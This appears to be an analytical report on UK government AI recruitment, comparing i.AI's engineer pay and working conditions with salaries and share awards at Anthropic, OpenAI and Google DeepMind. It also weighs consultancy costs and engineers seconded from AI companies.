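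The labs also want good engineers who have never trained a model. OpenAI's *Software Engineer, Model Deployment* requires five years' experience of building production systems, but no specialised experience with GPUs, the chips that run AI models. Someone with that background could easily apply to i.AI instead. Anthropic has advertised for applied AI engineers, a job title i.AI also uses, and for solutions architects, who have to explain the technology to people outside the company.

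| Job in London | Salary |
|---|---|
| Research engineer, scaling (Anthropic) | £260,000–£630,000 |
| Research engineer, pretraining (Anthropic) | £250,000–£435,000 |
| Researcher, training (OpenAI) | £170,000–£445,000 |
| Software engineer, model deployment (OpenAI) | £194,000–£280,000 |
| Applied AI engineer (Anthropic) | £240,000–£255,000 |
| Solutions architect, applied AI (Anthropic) | £150,000–£170,000 |

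Both companies offer shares on top of these salaries. For the job with the same title as i.AI's, Anthropic pays £95,000 to £110,000 more than the top of i.AI's scale. The solutions architect's salary starts only £5,000 above the top of that scale.

Pay at Google DeepMind is harder to establish. Google's *Research Engineer, Gemini Large Scale Pretraining, DeepMind* (2026) offered $147,000 to $210,000 plus equity for a job in either London or California. That is about £111,000 to £159,000, which overlaps with i.AI's scale. But Google asked for only two years' experience, and the range may apply only in California. The company's UK accounts show £1.01bn in staff costs for 2024, recharged from other parts of Google's parent company, but not the number of employees, according to the forecasting company FutureSearch.

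OpenAI's accounts are more useful, and they show how much of its staff's pay is in shares. Its UK company had an average of 110 staff in 2025 and spent £258m on them, or about £2.3m each, according to Ingham's *Staff at OpenAI's UK arm cost £2.3m each on average in 2025* (2026). BriefTea's *OpenAI's 110 London staff got about £2.3m each last year* (2026) splits most of this into £87m of salaries and £168m of shares, or about £790,000 and £1.5m per person. The average total the year before was £1.1m per person.

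An i.AI engineer who moved to OpenAI would probably earn much less than the £2.3m average. The average salary is far above the top of either OpenAI range in the table, so a few very large packages, or large bonuses, probably raise it. The highest pay goes to researchers, according to IT之家's *OpenAI伦敦分部去年人均薪酬超230万英镑，堪比英超球星* (2026), a Chinese summary of the Guardian's report on the accounts. OpenAI was still private in 2025, so its staff could not sell their shares on a stock exchange. But an engineer who got a tenth of the average share award would still receive about £150,000 a year from it, more than i.AI's highest salary.

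### The case that government can't compete

Ordinary employers were outcompeting government for technical staff before the labs' pay rose this high. The government's *State of digital government review* of January 2025 found a 35% pay gap, worth £30,000 a year, between the public and private sectors for technical architects, who design how an organisation's computer systems fit together. At a Public Accounts Committee hearing that month, Little said that pay under the DDaT framework was "not going to be fully competitive", and the chair later put the number of digital vacancies at about 4,000. In March 2025 the committee reported that about half of the digital and data posts the civil service advertised in 2024 had gone unfilled.

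The shortage is worst among the people i.AI needs. David Knott, the government's chief technology officer, told the same hearing that digital and data specialists made up about 5.4% of the civil service, against a target of 6% and a share of 8% to 12% at comparable private organisations. Too few of the government's specialists were engineers, data scientists or people who build models, because departments outsource those jobs more than any others.

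Competition in London has since grown. Constantin (2026) wrote in *US AI giants are flocking to London. Here's why* that Anthropic and OpenAI were taking record amounts of office space while local start-ups came under pressure.

These government-wide figures predate i.AI's 2026 pay scale, which may have closed the gap with ordinary private-sector employers for applied AI engineers. The review's private-sector architect earned about £86,000 if the £30,000 gap is 35% of the private salary, or about £116,000 if it is 35% of the government salary. i.AI's range of £85,000 to £145,000 is competitive with both. It is not competitive with pay at the labs, and a further rise would have a limited effect because a government department cannot offer shares.

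### Why it may not have to match them

Alex Burghart, then a Cabinet Office minister, said in 2024 that specialists would take a pay cut to work in government. Some do. Mulgrew says that 10DS has recruited start-up founders and people from the labs, big technology companies and leading research institutes. He is more cautious than Burghart, saying that many people will accept less money if government makes the move "economically viable". He wants "missionaries, not mercenaries", and 10DS pays market rates "within reason".

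If Mulgrew is right, many engineers can't afford to join i.AI below a certain salary, however much they like the work. Its old pay was probably too low for some of them, and i.AI would hardly have needed to raise it so much if a sense of mission were enough.

Tax also narrows the pay gap. An employee in England pays 45% income tax and 2% national insurance on earnings above £125,140, so an engineer who turned down £240,000 from Anthropic to earn £145,000 at i.AI would give up £95,000 before tax but only about £50,000 after it.

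The pension also helps slightly. OpenAI offers UK staff an employer contribution of 4%, or about £7,800 on a salary of £194,000, while i.AI contributes about £20,700 for a Level 7 engineer. Little told MPs that the government doesn't talk enough about its "incredibly generous" pension. That argument is weaker for i.AI than for most of the civil service, because about half of a Level 7 engineer's pay doesn't count towards the pension.

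Munby put more weight on the work itself. She told the Public Accounts Committee that recruitment succeeds where technical teams feel respected and can see their work reach the public, and fails where experienced specialists feel nobody listens to them, often in teams led by policy officials. Incubator for AI's *Careers*, which is an advert, makes the same appeal through Gavin Edwards, a principal AI engineer at i.AI. He describes watching the prime minister launch something he had built, an experience few engineers at a lab could claim.

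Little added that, in the polling she had seen, pay was not the main thing that attracted people to the public sector. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because people drawn to public service will naturally give reasons other than money, and some may not like to admit that money matters. A survey of engineers who turned i.AI down would be more useful, but nobody seems to have published one.

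Pay cuts are also much easier for some people than for others. Mulgrew described a 10DS fellow called Will, who had dropped out of Harvard, started a company, got it into the start-up programme Y Combinator and "made a bit of money" before joining government. Someone with savings can afford a few years on a lower salary, but an equally good engineer with children and a London mortgage might not be able to. If government relies on people accepting lower pay, it will miss many of those who can't afford to.

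The 10DS fellowship's very low acceptance rate doesn't show that government is outcompeting frontier labs for technical staff, because the rate depends on how many people applied as well as how good they were. An employer can reject 99% of its applicants even if the engineers it most wanted never applied.

A better reason for optimism is that i.AI is small. It has about 60 staff, not all of them engineers, so it needs only a few dozen people who prefer its work to the alternatives. The labs can't hire every good engineer in London, and OpenAI's 110 staff there included salespeople and lobbyists as well as researchers. Most of i.AI's applicants probably have no offer from a lab and are comparing i.AI with a bank, a start-up or an ordinary software company. i.AI has a good chance against those employers, though recruiting will get harder if the labs keep expanding and hire more engineers of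 the kind described in OpenAI's model deployment advert.

### When staff leave for the labs

i.AI has lost people to the labs and uses this as a selling point. The Incubator for Artificial Intelligence lists Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI among the places where its former staff now work, and says that its success "accelerates careers". The list also includes Poolside, an AI company, and Entrepreneurs First, which backs new start-ups. On the Incubator for AI careers page, James Lowe, now at Anthropic, says that the team "proved that government could innovate, build and pioneer".

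These moves are good evidence that i.AI can hire people the labs want, at least for a while. The labs' high salaries may even help it recruit, because an engineer early in their career might take less money for two years if the experience improved their chances of a job at Anthropic.

Little defended this kind of arrangement. She told MPs that many people want to join government on secondment but not to stay, and that this is "okay". She also wanted civil servants to do "tours of duty" in the private sector and come back with new skills. Secondment into government works well for an adviser who brings in outside knowledge, but it is riskier for a team that builds software, because somebody has to maintain the software after the person who wrote it leaves.

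Short stays also mean a lot of hiring. If i.AI had 30 engineers on its 24-month contracts and none of them extended, it would have to hire 15 a year to stay the same size. By comparison, its whole staff grew by only about 14 in the thirteen months to July 2026. Each new engineer would also need time to learn how government works and to hand over at the end, so i.AI would get well under two years of full work from each.

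The public sector keeps the skills of some people who leave i.AI, whose list of destinations includes the NHS and the Ministry of Justice. An engineer who leaves for OpenAI has probably still justified their salary if they first finished a tool and trained a successor, but not if they left halfway through a project. i.AI has not published how long its leavers stayed or what happened to their projects, so it is impossible to say which kind of departure is more common.

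i.AI's engineers may also have a conflict of interest, because they build tools on models from companies that may later employ them. Someone who hopes to work at Anthropic next year might be reluctant to recommend a competitor's model. There is no public evidence that this has happened, but if i.AI uses the prospect of lab jobs to attract applicants, it should be careful about who chooses its suppliers.

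### Are engineers cheaper than consultants?

If i.AI can't fill a post, it may have to buy the work from a consultancy, so the price of a consultant roughly limits what it makes sense to pay an engineer. Wani's estimate, once corrected for the pension rule, is that an engineer costs about £146,000 to £158,000 a year, compared with £198,000 to £308,000 for a consultant.

That corrected figure may be too low, because it includes only 20% for overheads, or about £24,000 to £26,000. Employer's national insurance alone would take £15,000 to £16,500 of this, leaving less than £10,000 for the office, equipment, software and hiring. Adding national insurance separately brings the cost of the engineer to about £161,000 to £175,000, which is almost Wani's original estimate. The extra cost matters more to i.AI's budget than to the taxpayer, since national insurance goes back to the Treasury.

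The estimate is also for a Level 5 engineer. On the same assumptions, with national insurance inside the 20%, a Level 7 engineer costs about £199,000 a year, slightly more than the cheapest consultant. If the alternative is a consultant at £900 a day, i.AI's top salary is therefore about the most it can justify on this comparison. If the alternative costs £1,400 a day, i.AI could pay an engineer about £236,000, close to what Anthropic pays its applied AI engineers, before the consultant became cheaper. Both limits assume that i.AI has 220 days of work a year for the person.

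The comparison leaves out some advantages of consultants. A department can stop paying them when a project ends, and it can ask the firm to replace someone who isn't good enough. However, a consultant may know little about the department at the start. The comparison also leaves out independent contractors, who may charge less than a Big Four firm.

The strongest argument for employing engineers is that they can make some purchases unnecessary. Mulgrew says the Cabinet Office was about to pay a law firm £1.5m to analyse every UK statute. Instead, an engineer from 10DS spent a couple of weeks with the in-house lawyers and built a tool they can rerun whenever the law changes. That £1.5m would pay for about ten Level 5 engineers for a year.

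Mulgrew told this story in a recruitment talk. He didn't say how long the lawyers spent checking the results, or whether the tool's analysis was as good as the firm's would have been. But even if the real saving was a third of what he suggested, it would have paid for three engineers. Savings like this probably matter more than the difference between an engineer's salary and a consultant's day rate, though they depend on having an engineer good enough to spot them.

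### Engineers from AI companies

AI companies could instead lend engineers to government, or pay for them, which would avoid the salary problem. i.AI has tried a version of this. In February 2026 it took on seven researchers through the Open-Source AI Fellowship, which Meta funded with a $1m grant to the Alan Turing Institute. Secondments are already common in other parts of government. Munby told MPs that DSIT had brought in more than 100 people through its secondment programme in the department's first year, though she didn't say how many came from technology companies.

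Labs also help on particular projects. DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind* (2025) sets out a plan to work together on AI in the UK. Mulgrew describes Extract, i.AI's planning tool, as a collaboration with Google DeepMind. Extract runs on Google's Gemini model.

The main objection to borrowing engineers from these companies is that they also want to sell to government. OpenAI's London office has sales and government affairs teams, IT之家 reported, and in December 2025 the company hired George Osborne, a former chancellor, to lead its work with national governments. An engineer on loan from a lab would learn what departments need and how they make decisions, which would help the lab's sales team. The engineer would also know the lab's models best and would tend to build with them, even without meaning to favour the lab.

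The Open-Source AI Fellowship avoids some of this. Meta's money goes through an independent institute, and government can keep using and changing the open-source software without Meta. But Meta could stop paying, and the researchers may take their knowledge with them when they leave. Engineers paid for by AI companies can be useful on short, open projects. i.AI would still need its own engineers to decide which company's models to use, because nobody on a supplier's payroll should make that choice.
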